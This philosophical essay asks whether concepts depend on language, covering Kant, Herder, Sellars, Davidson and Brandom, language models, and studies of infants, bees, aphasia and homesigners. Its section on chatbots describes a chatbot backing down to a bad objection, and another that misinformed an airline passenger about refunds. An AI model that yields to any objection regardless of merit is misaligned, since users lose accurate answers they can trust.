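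Kant compared the process to epigenesis, the theory that an embryo takes shape gradually instead of growing from a complete miniature. Lu-Adler points out that Kant's version still included some preformation, because he thought an organism starts with "germs" and predispositions that limit what it can become.

This could stop the regress about comparison. A child putting red blocks in one pile and blue in another treats blocks as the same or different before she can think about sameness. Her mind would be following a law, and she would get the concept later by noticing what she was already doing. It is uncertain whether Kant meant this. Lu-Adler notes that the laws he had in mind may be the categories themselves or more basic logical rules. The solution works only if a mind can follow the laws before it has the concepts. Even if it can, Kant doesn't say exactly when the child stops merely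 following the law and starts having the concept.

Kant's theory of original acquisition is also compatible with the idea that children acquire the categories only when someone speaks to them. He says that experience provides the occasion for acquiring the categories, and hearing other people talk is an experience. If Kant is right, though, nobody learns what a cause is from being told, since a listener without the concept could not understand the explanation.

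### From judging to speaking

Kant never set out an argument that language depends on concepts. Readers can construct one from his theory of judgement:

1. To assert something and mean it is to make a judgement in words.
2. To judge is to combine representations in a way that claims to hold of the object, and not only of one's own state.
3. Nobody can judge without concepts.
4. So nobody can assert anything and mean it without concepts.
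5. Asking, supposing and the other full uses of language need the same abilities as asserting.
6. So full language use requires concepts.
7. Language use does not explain why thinkers have concepts in the first place.

Steps 2 and 3 are Kant's own. Steps 1 and 5 are reconstruction, though he provides material for both. His discussion of the sentence "If there is a perfect justice, the obstinately wicked are punished" supports step 5. Someone who says this does not assert that there is a perfect justice, but she must be able to think it as a possibility, which Kant counts as a kind of judgement. Similarly, someone who asks whether the glass is fragile must think of its being fragile without asserting it. "Hello" and "ouch" don't fit this pattern, but a creature that could say nothing else would hardly be using language in the full sense.

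Kant also came close to stating the conclusion. According to a student's notes from his metaphysics lectures, which Lu-Adler quotes, he said that without the pure concepts of the understanding "we could not think or speak at all". In another set of notes, he imagines a "transcendental grammar" that would trace the forms of human language to these concepts.

Anyone who accepts Kant's account of judging should accept the argument as far as step 6. Someone could object that a dog judges that its owner is at the door without having any concepts. A Kantian would answer either that the dog only associates the footsteps with its owner or that it has a concept after all. Which answer they give depends on how demanding their notion of a concept is.

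A defender of the language-first view can accept steps 1 to 6, because on that view too every assertion involves concepts. Those steps therefore do not show that concepts come before language. The two views disagree over step 7. In Kant's favour, the categories have their source in the understanding, and the woman looking at the three trees forms her concept without being told what the trees are called. But elsewhere Kant says things that count against step 7.

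### Thinking as speaking with oneself

In his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant writes that thinking is speaking with oneself. He also claims that people born deaf can never attain more than an "analogue of reason", a phrase philosophers of the time used for the habits of expectation that animals rely on in place of reason. He argues that sounds are the best signs for concepts because they don't depict anything. A person born deaf who learns to speak feels only the movements of the lips, tongue and jaw, and Kant doubts that such a person thinks with real concepts.

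Kant offers no evidence about any deaf person, although some was available. European teachers had been arguing for years over whether to teach deaf pupils speech or signs. The Abbé de l'Épée in Paris taught a system that combined his pupils' own signs with grammatical ones. Babinski describes how his work inspired the emperor Joseph II to found an institute for the deaf in Vienna in 1779. A hand sign can be just as unlike what it stands for as a spoken word is. So even if Kant was right about why sounds suit concepts, he had no reason to think that only sounds suit them. Descartes had known a century and a half earlier that deaf people invent signs.

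Kant made a similar mistake about whole peoples. Lu-Adler documents lectures in which he said that "Oriental" nations, including the Chinese and the Hindus, thought in images and could not judge through concepts. This claim was prejudiced and false. Anyone who ties concepts to one sort of language risks the same error, because it is easy to deny concepts to people whose language one has not learned.

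The *Anthropology* grew out of popular lectures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's View of the Mind and Consciousness of Self* calls it often superficial beside the *Critique of Pure Reason*. But Kant links thought to words in several other places, so defenders of the prerequisite view can't easily dismiss these passages. Logicians of his day commonly said that a judgement exists in thought and becomes a proposition when someone puts it into words. In Jäsche's *Logic*, Kant rejects this distinction because he thinks nobody could judge at all without words. The tree example comes from the same book, so a reader who relies on it can't dismiss the remark about words as unreliable. Another student recorded Kant as saying that we can make concepts for ourselves only through language.

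One passage in the *Critique of Pure Reason* seems to put concepts before words. Sancho-Adamson, in *Kant’s Philosophy of Language of Philosophy*, quotes Kant's complaint that a thinker often cannot find an expression that exactly suits his concept. Such a thinker apparently has the concept already and lacks only the word. But Kant adds that without the right expression the thinker cannot make himself intelligible even to himself. The passage is also about finding a technical term, which is a problem for people who have already mastered a language. It shows that one concept can come before its word, but not whether anyone could have concepts with no words at all.

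### How scholars reconcile the texts

Lu-Adler finds an apparent circle in Kant's remarks, since thinking needs words and speaking needs the categories, and suggests that he would reject the question of which comes first. On this reading, reason and language develop together, as farming improves land that could already bear crops. Kant's 1786 essay on the beginnings of human history opens with a couple who can already talk and think, because he believed any account of how they reached that stage would be guesswork.

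Others also think that Kant saw thought and language as closely connected. Tritschler, in *Kant and Herder on Reason's Relation to Language*, argues that for Kant a judgement becomes real only through its expression in language. This contradicts the standard account, in which Kant puts reason first and his former student Johann Gottfried Herder puts language first. According to Lu-Adler, Michael Forster agrees that Kant made thought depend on language but thinks he was only following a German tradition going back to Leibniz.

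Capozzi, in *Kant, Soemmerring and the Importance of the Sense of Hearing*, offers a reason why the idea grew stronger in Kant's last years. In 1796 Samuel Thomas Soemmerring published a book in which he called hearing the most important sense, and Kant contributed a comment to it. Soemmerring's influence would help explain why Kant's remarks about language focus so much on hearing.

If these scholars are right, Kant did not believe that people have concepts before they learn to speak, but he could still believe that concepts come first in explanation. People need numerals of some kind to do long division, whether on paper or in their heads. Any numerals will do, because the rules of arithmetic make what they are doing division and determine whether the answer is correct. In the same way, Kant could say that people need words of some kind to judge, but that the rules of judging explain what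 makes those words an assertion.

This works well for the categories, which Kant thinks all people share, whatever language they speak. It works less well for TREE or FRAGILE. If people can make such concepts only through language, as Kant holds according to the student's notes, then language partly explains why anyone has them, and step 7 is false of them. Kant therefore supports the prerequisite view firmly for a few very general concepts, but much more weakly for the thousands of ordinary ones.

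Some present-day philosophers make a weaker claim. Hanna allows that people can form concepts of things that have no names yet, and requires only that a speaker *could* convey each concept in some language. One test is whether the speaker could explain the concept by telephone to someone who cannot see the thing but remembers seeing such things. This view connects concepts to language without making either the source of the other.

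### The objection of Hamann and Herder

Two of Kant's contemporaries thought that he had the dependence between concepts and language the wrong way round. Johann Georg Hamann, a friend of his in Königsberg, wrote to Herder in 1784 that reason *is* language. That year he also wrote a short "metacritique" of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, which was published only in 1800, after his death. Hamann accused Kant of trying to purify reason of tradition, experience and finally language. He considered language reason's only instrument, and thought that it rests only on custom and use. His main argument is against Kant's separation of sensibility from understanding. A word is a sound or written mark that we perceive with the senses, but it also has a meaning that we grasp with the understanding. Hamann concluded that ordinary speech already unites the two abilities that Kant had artificially separated.

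A Kantian can reply that Kant never claimed that the two abilities work separately. He distinguished them to say what each contributes, and he insisted that only their union yields knowledge. It also matters little that he had to write his theory of reason in German, because a written theory needs language even when its subject, such as digestion, does not.

Hamann's point about custom is harder to answer. Kant derived his twelve categories from a list of the forms of judgement, which he adapted from logicians who had worked with sentences in European languages. He may have mistaken some features of those languages for features of all thought. For example, he wanted his transcendental grammar to show how the present, perfect and past perfect tenses lie "in our understanding", but those are tenses of Latin and German. Mandarin does not mark tense on its verbs, and its speakers have no trouble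 thinking about the past. A Kantian can revise the list and still hold that *some* basic concepts come before any language. But if the forms of sentences are a poor guide to those concepts, it is difficult to find out what they are.

Herder's essay on the origin of language, which won a Berlin Academy prize in 1771, gives an account of how reason and language arise together. He imagines a person who has a stream of images passing before the senses, stops at one of them, a sheep, and picks out its bleating as the mark by which to recognize it again. For Herder that inner mark is already a word, "a word of the soul" in the translation that Lu-Adler quotes, and language begins with it. He says he cannot conceive of even the first human thought without a dialogue, or an attempt at one, within the soul.

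A Kantian can reply that picking out the mark already requires concepts. When the sheep comes back and bleats again, the person has to recognise the same sound and take it to belong to the same kind of animal. That requires some grasp of sameness, and of a thing that has properties and still exists when it is silent. Lu-Adler constructs such a reply on Kant's behalf, in which reflection can create a language only under the constraints of the categories. This reply also includes the objection that Herder explains where words come from but says little about how people connect them into sentences. A speaker who had only a mark for each animal could not say that the sheep is not bleating, or that it will bleat if the dog comes.

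Herder also holds that a human being could invent language without needing to communicate. The person at the pasture forms the first word without making a sound or having learned anything from anyone. If a silent mark in one person's mind counts as a word, saying that thought needs words comes very close to saying that thought needs concepts, which Kant already believed. To be a real alternative to Kant's theory, the objection has to be about public language, which children learn from other people. It then becomes a form of the language-first view, which Sellars defended although he took a great deal from Kant.

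## The view that concepts come from learning a language

The twentieth-century American philosophers Wilfrid Sellars and Donald Davidson both denied that anyone could have concepts before learning words for them. Davidson argued that a creature can have beliefs only if it understands what others say. Sellars thought that nobody is aware of a thing *as* red, or *as* a glass, before learning to talk about such things. Brandom (2018), who calls Sellars his philosophical hero, turned Sellars's idea into a theory of concepts as moves in conversation.

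These views tie concepts more closely to language than Descartes did. According to Ludwig's *Triangulation Triangulated* (2011), Davidson held that being able to speak a language and interpret other speakers is necessary and sufficient for having beliefs. If so, anything with that ability thinks, though a listener could still be wrong about whether a fluent speaker has it.

### Davidson's argument from error

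Davidson begins *Thought and talk* (1975) with the point that speaking depends on thinking, since someone who says "The candle is out" must intend to use words that are true only if a certain candle is out. He then argues that thinking depends just as much on speaking. He therefore accepts the prerequisite view's claim that speech depends on thought but rejects its claim that concepts don't come from language. *Language and Thought* (2013) describes his position as the view that thought and talk emerge together.

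Donald Davidson's argument came from his theory of how we understand each other. Suppose a traveller hears people say "Es regnet" and notices that they mostly accept the sentence as true when it is raining nearby. She guesses that it means that it is raining. Her guess works only if she also assumes that these people usually know when it is raining, so she has to work out what they believe and what their words mean at the same time.

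Someone trying to work out what a speechless animal believes has no words to work from. Couto (2022) illustrates the difficulty with Fido, a dog who wags his tail when his owner comes home. If the owner is the President of the United States, we could not tell from the wagging whether Fido believes that the President is home. But this shows only that it is hard to say exactly what a dog believes. Partway through his essay, Davidson himself calls what he has outlined so far "a proposal we need not accept".

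His main argument, which also appears in *Rational Animals* (1982), has these steps:

1. A creature that has any thoughts has beliefs.
2. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
3. Having the concept of belief involves grasping that a belief can be false, because the world may differ from how one takes it to be.
4. A creature can grasp this only by communicating with others about a world they share.
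5. Such communication requires language.
6. So a creature without language has no thoughts.

On this view, a creature without language would have no thoughts, and therefore no concepts, since concepts are what thinkers think with. Few people object to the first step of the argument, that attitudes such as fear require beliefs. Someone who fears that a glass will break, for example, must believe that there is a glass.

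### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Davidson supports the second step with an example about surprise. A man believes he has a coin in his pocket, turns the pocket out, and finds nothing. To be surprised, in Davidson's sense, he has to notice that his belief was wrong, which is a thought about a belief. This is plausible, but it shows only that surprise requires the concept of belief. Davidson's argument also requires that every believer can be surprised in this sense, and the example gives no reason to think that.

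The main objection to his argument is that a creature could have beliefs, and even correct them, without ever thinking about beliefs. Suppose a dog digs where it buried a bone, finds nothing, and tries the next flower bed. It seems to have changed its mind about where the bone is. It must represent bones and places to do that, but it doesn't obviously need to represent its own mind. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) similarly questions why the concept of belief should have this special importance.

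Davidson would answer that improving a creature's behaviour doesn't give it a concept. He compares toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow. A heat-seeking missile also changes course when its target moves, and we don't credit it with beliefs. It is fair to ask for a line between believing and merely reacting, but that line could fall somewhere between the missile and a creature that thinks about beliefs. A dog is far more flexible than a missile, since it can use what it has learned about the garden to find a bone today and to avoid the neighbour's cat tomorrow.

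The third step raises the question of how much the concept of belief involves, and Roskies considers several answers in *Davidson’s Master Argument*. On a demanding one, a child has the concept only when she can work out that someone who missed a change will act on a false belief. Most developmental psychologists think children can do this at about four. Yet two- and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is hard to deny that they have beliefs. If the demanding answer is right, then, the second step is false of children who can already talk.

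A less demanding answer is that the child needs only some sense that things can turn out differently from how she took them to be. Roskies argues that infants have this sense before they speak, since they look longer at outcomes that should be impossible. Davidson could reply that staring at something unexpected does not amount to recognising a mistake. The reply is reasonable, but it raises the standard again, and if he raises it too far he will have to deny that two-year-olds who can talk have beliefs.

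Davidson defends the fourth step with what he calls *triangulation*. When a child says "table", many things have caused her to say it, including the table, the light coming from it, and the pattern on her retina. Nothing about the child alone determines which of these causes she is talking about. If a teacher also responds to the table, and to the child's saying "table", the two lines of cause and effect meet at the table, and this makes her word, and eventually her thought, about the table. The teacher can also disagree with her.

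Triangulation may explain how a thought comes to be about one thing rather than another, but Davidson needs it to explain how someone grasps the possibility of error. Roskies objects that a child would already have to see the teacher as part of an outside world before she could compare the teacher's responses with her own. Roskies also points out that two creatures could triangulate through joint action, without speech. For example, two people who lift a table together, and put it down when one of them winces, are responding to the table and to each other. The possibility of triangulating without speech is a serious problem for the fifth step. *Language and Thought* also objects that people interpret nonlinguistic utterances before they interpret language.

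Couto proposes that Davidson meant only that nobody could ever confirm that speechless creatures think, not that they lack thought. This reading would make Davidson's conclusion a claim about evidence, close to what Descartes told Henry More about animals in 1649. The claim would be easier to defend and would not challenge the prerequisite view. But this reading is hard to reconcile with Davidson's statement that nothing can think "unless it is an interpreter of the speech of another".

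### Sellars and the necktie shop

Sellars reached a similar conclusion by thinking about perception. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), he claimed that all awareness of sorts, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". He was arguing against the idea that a child first notices red just by having it in front of her and then learns what to call it.

Sellars accepted that babies have sensations and can respond differently to red and blue blocks. But he thought that being aware of a block *as red* requires more, because it means treating the block's being red as something one could be right or wrong about and give reasons for. He called this placing it in "the logical space of reasons".

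Sellars's best-known example is a young man named John who sells neckties. Soon after his shop installs electric lighting, John shows a customer, Jim, a tie that he calls green. Jim takes him outside, where the tie is plainly blue. John learns to stop calling such ties green under the new lights, and eventually to say that they only *look* green. Sellars concludes that even reporting a colour requires knowing something about the conditions in which people can see colours properly. Nobody could therefore have GREEN as their only concept, although Fodor's theory would allow it.

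The example shows convincingly that a good grasp of GREEN involves other concepts, but it is less clear that even a basic grasp does. A three-year-old who calls grass green has probably never thought about lighting, and it seems harsh to say that she isn't yet aware of the grass as green. Sellars could say that she has part of the ability and will gradually get the rest, but then it is no longer obvious that the part she has must come from language.

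### What someone commits herself to in calling a glass red

Brandom explains this ability in more detail. On his account, to make a claim is to take on a commitment that others may ask the speaker to justify. People keep track of each speaker's commitments and of which ones the speaker is *entitled* to, much as players keep score in a game. To have the concept RED is to know how calling something red changes the score.

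Suppose a dinner guest points to a glass and says, "That glass is red." She is committed to the claim that it is coloured, and she can't also be entitled to say that it is clear. If the host asks how she knows, she can answer that she sees it. She may also infer that the glass will match his red plates, and that it will still be red after he washes it.

Then the host pours out the wine, and the glass turns out to be clear. She must withdraw her claim that it is red and whatever she based on that claim, including the remark about the plates. She may keep her claim that the glass is on the table, since that didn't depend on its colour, and she can still say that the glass *looked* red. A parrot that squawks "red" at the same glass has nothing to withdraw, and it will squawk "red" again at the next glass of wine.

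Some of these connections are stricter than others. Anyone who calls a curtain scarlet is committed to its being red. Someone who calls a tomato ripe is usually entitled to conclude that it is red, but she loses that entitlement if she learns that the tomato is a yellow variety.

Fodor's objection to Peacocke also applies here. People who agree about which things are red can still draw different conclusions from the fact that something is red, since a wine merchant and a fire officer know different things about red objects. If every inference helps determine which concept a person has, no two people have quite the same concept. Brandom accepts that speakers' inferences differ, and says that they understand each other by keeping track of the differences. This describes many conversations well, but it gives up the simple idea that two people who disagree about a red glass are using the same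 concept.

### Learning a first word

The most natural objection to this view is that a child seems to need a concept before she can learn her first word. Suppose she learns "red" from the rule that one should say it when one sees something red. To follow the rule, she must be able to tell when she is seeing something red, so she must already have the concept she was supposed to get by learning the word. Similarly, if people learned a language by learning its rules, they would need an earlier language in which to understand those rules, and a still earlier one to learn that language, and so on.

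Sellars raised this regress himself in the 1950s. He answered that a child can come to behave as a rule requires without obeying the rule. In a 1974 passage quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he describes behaviour that shows a pattern because someone has reinforced the tendency to produce it and discouraged departures from it. The learner need not intend the pattern or even know about it.

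Parents think that a child ought to say "red" when she is looking at red things, much as we think that a clock ought to strike on the hour. The clock obeys no rule, and its owner has to fix it when it doesn't strike. Similarly, the child doesn't need to know the rule at first, because her parents know it and smile or correct her accordingly. She picks up the habit of saying "red", then of not calling the same thing green, and later of taking back a word when someone shows her that it was wrong. When enough of these habits fit together, she has the concept RED. She can then learn the rule itself and eventually teach it to her own child.

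This stops the regress, because acquiring a habit doesn't require a concept. It also assumes that the child can already do a good deal before she has language. She has to extend "red" from a few samples to new things in roughly the way her parents do, and Davidson grants that a learner "instinctively classes together" certain situations. Defenders of the prerequisite view can say that this classing is already a simple use of concepts. Sellars would say that it is only a reliable response, like the parrot's. The two sides then disagree about how much a thinker must be able to do before we credit it with a concept, and the regress doesn't support either side.

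Sellars's answer also depends on trainers who already have concepts, so it can explain how each new child learns but not how the first speakers acquired concepts. He described the original change to conceptual thinking as a jump to something new, but that description does not explain how the change happened.

Gauker (2025), in *Sellars and Davidson on meaning-matching*, points out that Davidson's theory has its own regress problem. The traveller understands "Es regnet" by matching it with her own sentence "It is raining", which helps only if she understands her own sentence. If she understands it by matching it with another sentence, the process never ends. If she understands it because she thinks in an inner language that needs no interpreting, she seems to have concepts that don't come from any public language.

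Gauker rejects the inner language too, and suggests that the most basic communication rests on thinking in images. Two people moving a sofa, for example, could each picture it going through the door and use "up" and "left" to coordinate. If he is right, a rich kind of thinking comes before language and is not conceptual. That would rescue the language-first view of concepts but make it less striking, since much intelligent behaviour would not depend on concepts.

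### Conceptual role and what text can teach

Sellars's account of the child's training also describes fairly well how engineers train a chatbot. They reward some patterns of response and discourage others, and the model need not know any rule at the start. Anyone who thinks a child's habits can add up to a concept can't deny that a chatbot has concepts merely because it started with habits.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models probably do capture important parts of meaning. They based this on the theory that a concept's meaning lies in its *conceptual role*, or how it relates to other concepts. Many words, they wrote, "have no discernible referent at all" (quoted in Søgaard 2025, *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*). Nobody can point to Tuesday, for example, but anyone who knows that it follows Monday and comes every seven days knows most of what there is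 to know about it. Text contains an enormous number of such relations, so a system could learn them by reading.

Brandom's theory is about speakers' public obligations to each other, whereas Piantadosi and Hill's is about relations among a system's internal states. Their theory could therefore be true of a creature that had never learned a language. It supports the claim that models can get concepts from text, but not the claim that concepts always come that way.

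Søgaard gives a further reason to think that models have learned such relations. A model is generally too small to memorise all its training text, so it has to find patterns that let it predict the rest. To infer that someone who bought a car bought a vehicle, it needs to represent in some way that cars are vehicles. This is a good argument against the idea that a model only repeats stored sentences. But Søgaard also says that a system understands inferential meaning if it contains a broad map of how everyday concepts are related, and he allows that a database such as WordNet can be a map of this kind. WordNet is an electronic dictionary that records, for example, that scarlet is a kind of red, but it doesn't think about anything red. Having a concept must therefore involve *using* the relations, as a model does when it answers a question it has never encountered.

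Others have applied Brandom's theory directly to language models. In *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024, revised 2025), Arai and Tsugawa propose it as an alternative to the usual account of these models, which explains a word's meaning by the words it appears with. In *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* (2026), Poibeau draws a less favourable lesson from the theory. A model may refer to the right thing and still say something false about it, or say something different the next time. Poibeau therefore thinks the important questions are about assertion, commitment and accountability.

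### Holding a model to what it says

The main reply to Piantadosi and Hill is that if making a claim means taking on a commitment, a speaker must be answerable for what it says as well as know which sentences follow from which. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, reports that the original article uses Sellars's phrase in denying that present models have genuine understanding.

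In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton (2025) calls a speaker *norm-sensitive* if it follows the norms of conversation and adjusts when someone corrects it, and *norm-responsible* if it can own its commitments and answer for them. He argues that language models are norm-sensitive but not norm-responsible.

Suppose the chatbot tells the customer that her wine glass is fragile and needs two layers of bubble wrap. She replies that it is made of polycarbonate, a tough plastic. The chatbot then withdraws both the claim that the glass is fragile and the advice to use bubble wrap. It has done what Brandom's dinner guest did. Leighton attributes such behaviour to training, since human raters preferred answers that admitted mistakes. But children also learn to admit mistakes because adults prefer it, and we don't conclude that they never mean it.

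A better test is to give the chatbot a bad reason. If the customer says that her glass can't be fragile because it was expensive, a speaker who understands the claim that it is fragile should stand by that claim. A chatbot that backs down as politely as it would for a good reason is responding to the fact that she objected, regardless of whether her objection was any good.

The requirements for *owning* a commitment are harder to state. One condition is that the speaker can still answer for the claim later. A chatbot may have no record of what it told a customer when she returns the next week with a broken glass, although engineers can give it one. Another condition might be that the speaker bears the consequences of the claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, rejecting the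 airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But legal liability is too strict a condition, because a child who says that a window was already broken has made a claim even if her parents would have to pay for the damage.

Leighton also assumes that models have no beliefs. A language-first philosopher can't assume this, because on the language-first view, whether a speaker has beliefs depends on what it can do with language. If a model could defend its claims, withdraw them for good reasons and hold others to theirs, there would be a strong case that it has concepts. Anyone who still denied this would have to require something more than taking part in conversation.

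Davidson's theory requires the speaker and the listener to respond to the same things in the world. A chatbot that receives only a customer's words about her glass never responds to the glass itself. One that examines a photograph of the glass comes closer, and a robot that picks up the glass when she asks for it, and looks again when she says "not that one", comes closer still. Davidson did not rule out that a machine could meet this requirement. In *Rational Animals*, he declined to decide whether computers fail to be rational only because of how they came into existence.

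## Language and concepts apart in people and animals

If thinkers get concepts only by mastering a language, then infants, animals and people who have never had a language to learn should have none. If fluent speech is a good sign of concepts, fluent speakers whose grasp of concepts is much weaker than their speech suggests should be rare. Psychologists have looked for exceptions to both predictions, usually while studying other questions.

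### Tight and loose fits

English speakers say that they put an apple *in* a bowl and a cap *on* a pen. Korean speakers have to say whether the two things fit together tightly or loosely, and they use the verb *kkita* for tight fits. Adults tend to group such events as their language does, so many scientists thought that Korean children learned the distinction from Korean verbs.

Susan Hespos and Elizabeth Spelke tested five-month-olds from English-speaking homes (*Conceptual precursors to language*, 2004). Babies look at something new until it bores them, so the researchers showed each baby cylinders going into either tight-fitting or loose-fitting containers until the baby lost interest, and then showed both kinds. Babies who had tired of tight fits looked longer at loose ones, and vice versa. Christie and Gentner (2012), in *Language and Cognition in Development*, note that this held even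 when the babies had first seen cylinders placed *on* things and then saw them go *into* things. A baby who remembered only how the first scenes looked should have found all the later ones equally new.

These babies noticed a distinction that speakers of their parents' language don't have to mark. But someone can notice a distinction without having a concept of it, as with "r" and "l", and Hespos and Spelke themselves compare their result with babies' early sensitivity to speech sounds. The Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004) mentions other experiments that are better evidence of a concept. In these, infants used the fit between a container and the object inside it to predict how the container would behave when someone moved the object. They were drawing a consequence from the fit, which is part of having a concept on the ability account.

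It is also unclear how far the babies' category extends. Christie and Gentner point out that the cylinders and movements hardly varied from one trial to the next. In another study, by Casasola, the objects varied a great deal. Eighteen-month-olds in that study picked out the relation of one thing resting on another, which English does mark, only when they heard the word for it. Christie and Gentner suspect that infants form some of these categories during the experiment itself. If so, a word may help a child extend a category that she can form without it only when the examples vary little.

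English-speaking adults easily see the difference between a tight and a loose fit once someone points it out. American college students had failed to notice it in the early reports, which made English-speaking adults seem less perceptive than their babies. *Tight and loose are not created equal* reports that English speakers are sensitive to fit, more so to tight fits than to loose ones. Language may mainly affect what draws people's attention. In an experiment described in *Linguistic Skill and Stimulus-Driven Attention*, people searched for an object of a particular colour. A single loosely fitting object among tightly fitting ones slowed down Korean speakers but not German speakers.

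### Sameness in honeybees

Kant's woman looking at a spruce, a willow and a linden seemed to need some grasp of sameness before she could compare them. In 2001 the biologist Martin Giurfa and colleagues published a study of whether honeybees have such a grasp. Each bee flew past a colour at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two arms, one marked with the same colour and one with a different colour. It found sugar water if it chose the match. Once the bees had learned this with blue and yellow, the researchers replaced the colours with black-and-white stripes, either vertical or horizontal. The bees chose the matching stripes well above chance, although no one had rewarded them for doing so. Bees that had learned to match smells went on to match colours, and other bees learned to choose whatever differed from what they had met at the entrance.

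Changing the materials makes this a good experiment, because a bee that had learned only "after blue, choose blue" would not have known what to do with stripes. A bee could still have succeeded by remembering the last thing it saw and flying towards whatever resembled it. That is a general rule, but a bee could follow it without thinking of two things *as* the same. Researchers who use "concept" loosely can credit the bee with SAME, but anyone who accepts the generality constraint would want to know whether the bee can do anything else with sameness, which its choice of maze arm does not show.

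Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, cite studies in which apes, monkeys, crows, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives draw inferences and solve problems, apparently without language. But they also cite a finding that teaching young children or other primates a word or symbol for "same" can help them succeed on certain tasks about relations. So symbols may add something to what an animal starts with, even for a concept this basic.

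### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

It is harder to argue that a retired professor who has had a stroke lacks concepts than to argue this of a baby or a bee. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, which is a loss of language through brain damage. All three had extensive damage to the left side of the brain and had lost most of their grammar. None could build a new clause. When shown a picture of a man killing a lion and one of a lion killing a man, they could not reliably choose the one that matched "The man killed the lion".

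Order also matters in subtraction and division, so 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 have different answers. Varley and colleagues gave the men pairs like this, as well as problems with brackets.

| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentences of the man-and-lion kind (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| The same kind of sentence in writing (out of 100; guessing gives 50) | 42 | 43 | 49 |
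| Subtraction in either order (out of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order (out of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Problems with brackets (out of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

Someone who ignores the brackets in 36 ÷ (3 × 2) and works from left to right gets 24 instead of 6. The three men made that sort of mistake only seven times in 192 problems. S.O., the former professor, was also asked for larger and larger numbers that stayed below a limit. He wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, changed the last digit to get 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding digits.

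Two of the three were poor with number words, so they were probably not silently talking themselves through the sums. S.A. matched spoken numbers between 20 and 100 to the right digits less than half the time, yet he got 19 of 20 written subtractions right, some of them with three-digit numbers.

The men had learned arithmetic decades earlier, when they could speak, and Varley and colleagues accept that number words may matter for acquiring number concepts. The men also still understood many single words, so they are better evidence about thinking without grammar than about thinking without any language. A defender of the language-first view might reply that written arithmetic is itself a language, but this seems a weak reply for a follower of Sellars, because S.A. could not use digits to tell anyone that his tea was cold or to give a reason.

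Other patients with severe aphasia can still reason about causes, carry out a plan, or work out what another person believes. Varley and Siegal had earlier studied one who understood that someone who had not looked inside a familiar container would expect it to hold the usual thing. This patient could no longer understand other people's sentences, which is a problem for Davidson's claim that only someone who can interpret others' speech can think. Davidson could reply that the patient had once been able to interpret speech.

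### Adults who never had a language to learn

Descartes mentioned that people born deaf invent their own signs. Researchers have studied some adults in Nicaragua who did. These adults could not learn Spanish because they are deaf, and they grew up in hearing families with no access to a sign language. They communicate with *homesign*, a system of gestures that each developed at home. They are better evidence than the men with aphasia about where concepts come from, because nobody taught them a conventional language.

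Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, studied four homesigners aged 20 to 29. All four had jobs and friends and handled money. They could tell that a 20-unit note was worth more than a 10-unit note, and three of the four did better than chance on all the money tasks. The researchers showed them cards with pictures of objects and asked, by gesture, how many there were. For up to three objects, they always held up the right number of fingers. For larger sets, they were exactly right only 44 per cent of the time, even with no time limit, although their answers were usually close. One homesigner, retelling a story about ten sheep in a pen, held up nine fingers.

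Four hearing Nicaraguans who had never been to school did well on the larger sets, so lack of schooling was not the cause of the homesigners' errors. Two deaf people who used American Sign Language also did well, which rules out deafness and signing as causes. The experimenter, who knew no sign language, had explained the task to these two with the same gestures she used for the homesigners, so the homesigners probably hadn't misunderstood her. When the task was to match the number of objects or knocks without naming it, the homesigners got 33 per cent of the larger sets exactly right, compared with 91 per cent for the hearing group and 94 per cent for the signers.

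The homesigners did have some idea of exact number. In another task, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many there were, and then stirred the contents, left them alone, or added or removed some. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97 per cent of the time when the number stayed the same and never when it changed. They knew that a box of seven objects no longer holds seven if someone takes one out, but they apparently lacked a reliable way to tell seven from eight.

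They lacked a way of counting. People count with a list of number words, and Pitt (2022) describes a similar pattern among the Pirahã and the Mundurukú, two Amazonian peoples whose languages have no words for large exact numbers. Adults in both groups can reproduce a set of up to about four objects exactly, but they estimate for larger sets. Spaepen and colleagues suggest that the counting list may be essential, or that language may help in another way, for instance by providing stable symbols that reduce the load on memory. Tally marks or an abacus might work as well. If they would, then the concept SEVEN depends on having *some* system of symbols, much as long division does, and words are only the most common one. Four people are too few to settle much, though the difference between 33 and 91 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

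The concept of a false belief shows a similar dependence on language. In the usual test, a character puts a ball in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the person taking the test must predict where she will look. According to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign often pass years later than hearing children, even on versions that use hardly any words. Their vocabulary predicted their success, as did their grasp of sentences such as "she thinks that the ball is in the basket", which can be true even when the ball is in the box.

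Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas followed deaf adults and adolescents in Nicaragua who used a new sign language. Deaf children had created it after schools brought them together in the late 1970s and 1980s, and later pupils had made it richer. The adults, who had learned an early form of it as children, used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief test that used very little language. The adolescents did better, although they had about ten years' less social experience. Over the following two years, some of the adults learned more signs for thinking and knowing, and they also did better on the test. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, a study of adult homesigners, led to a similar conclusion, since a lifetime of watching and taking part in social interactions had not been enough for them to understand false beliefs.

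Both studies are small, and someone can fail this kind of test for reasons other than lacking the concept. But the adults obviously had beliefs, such as about where they had left their keys and when the bus came. If they really lacked the concept of belief, then they had beliefs without it, which Davidson's argument requires to be impossible.

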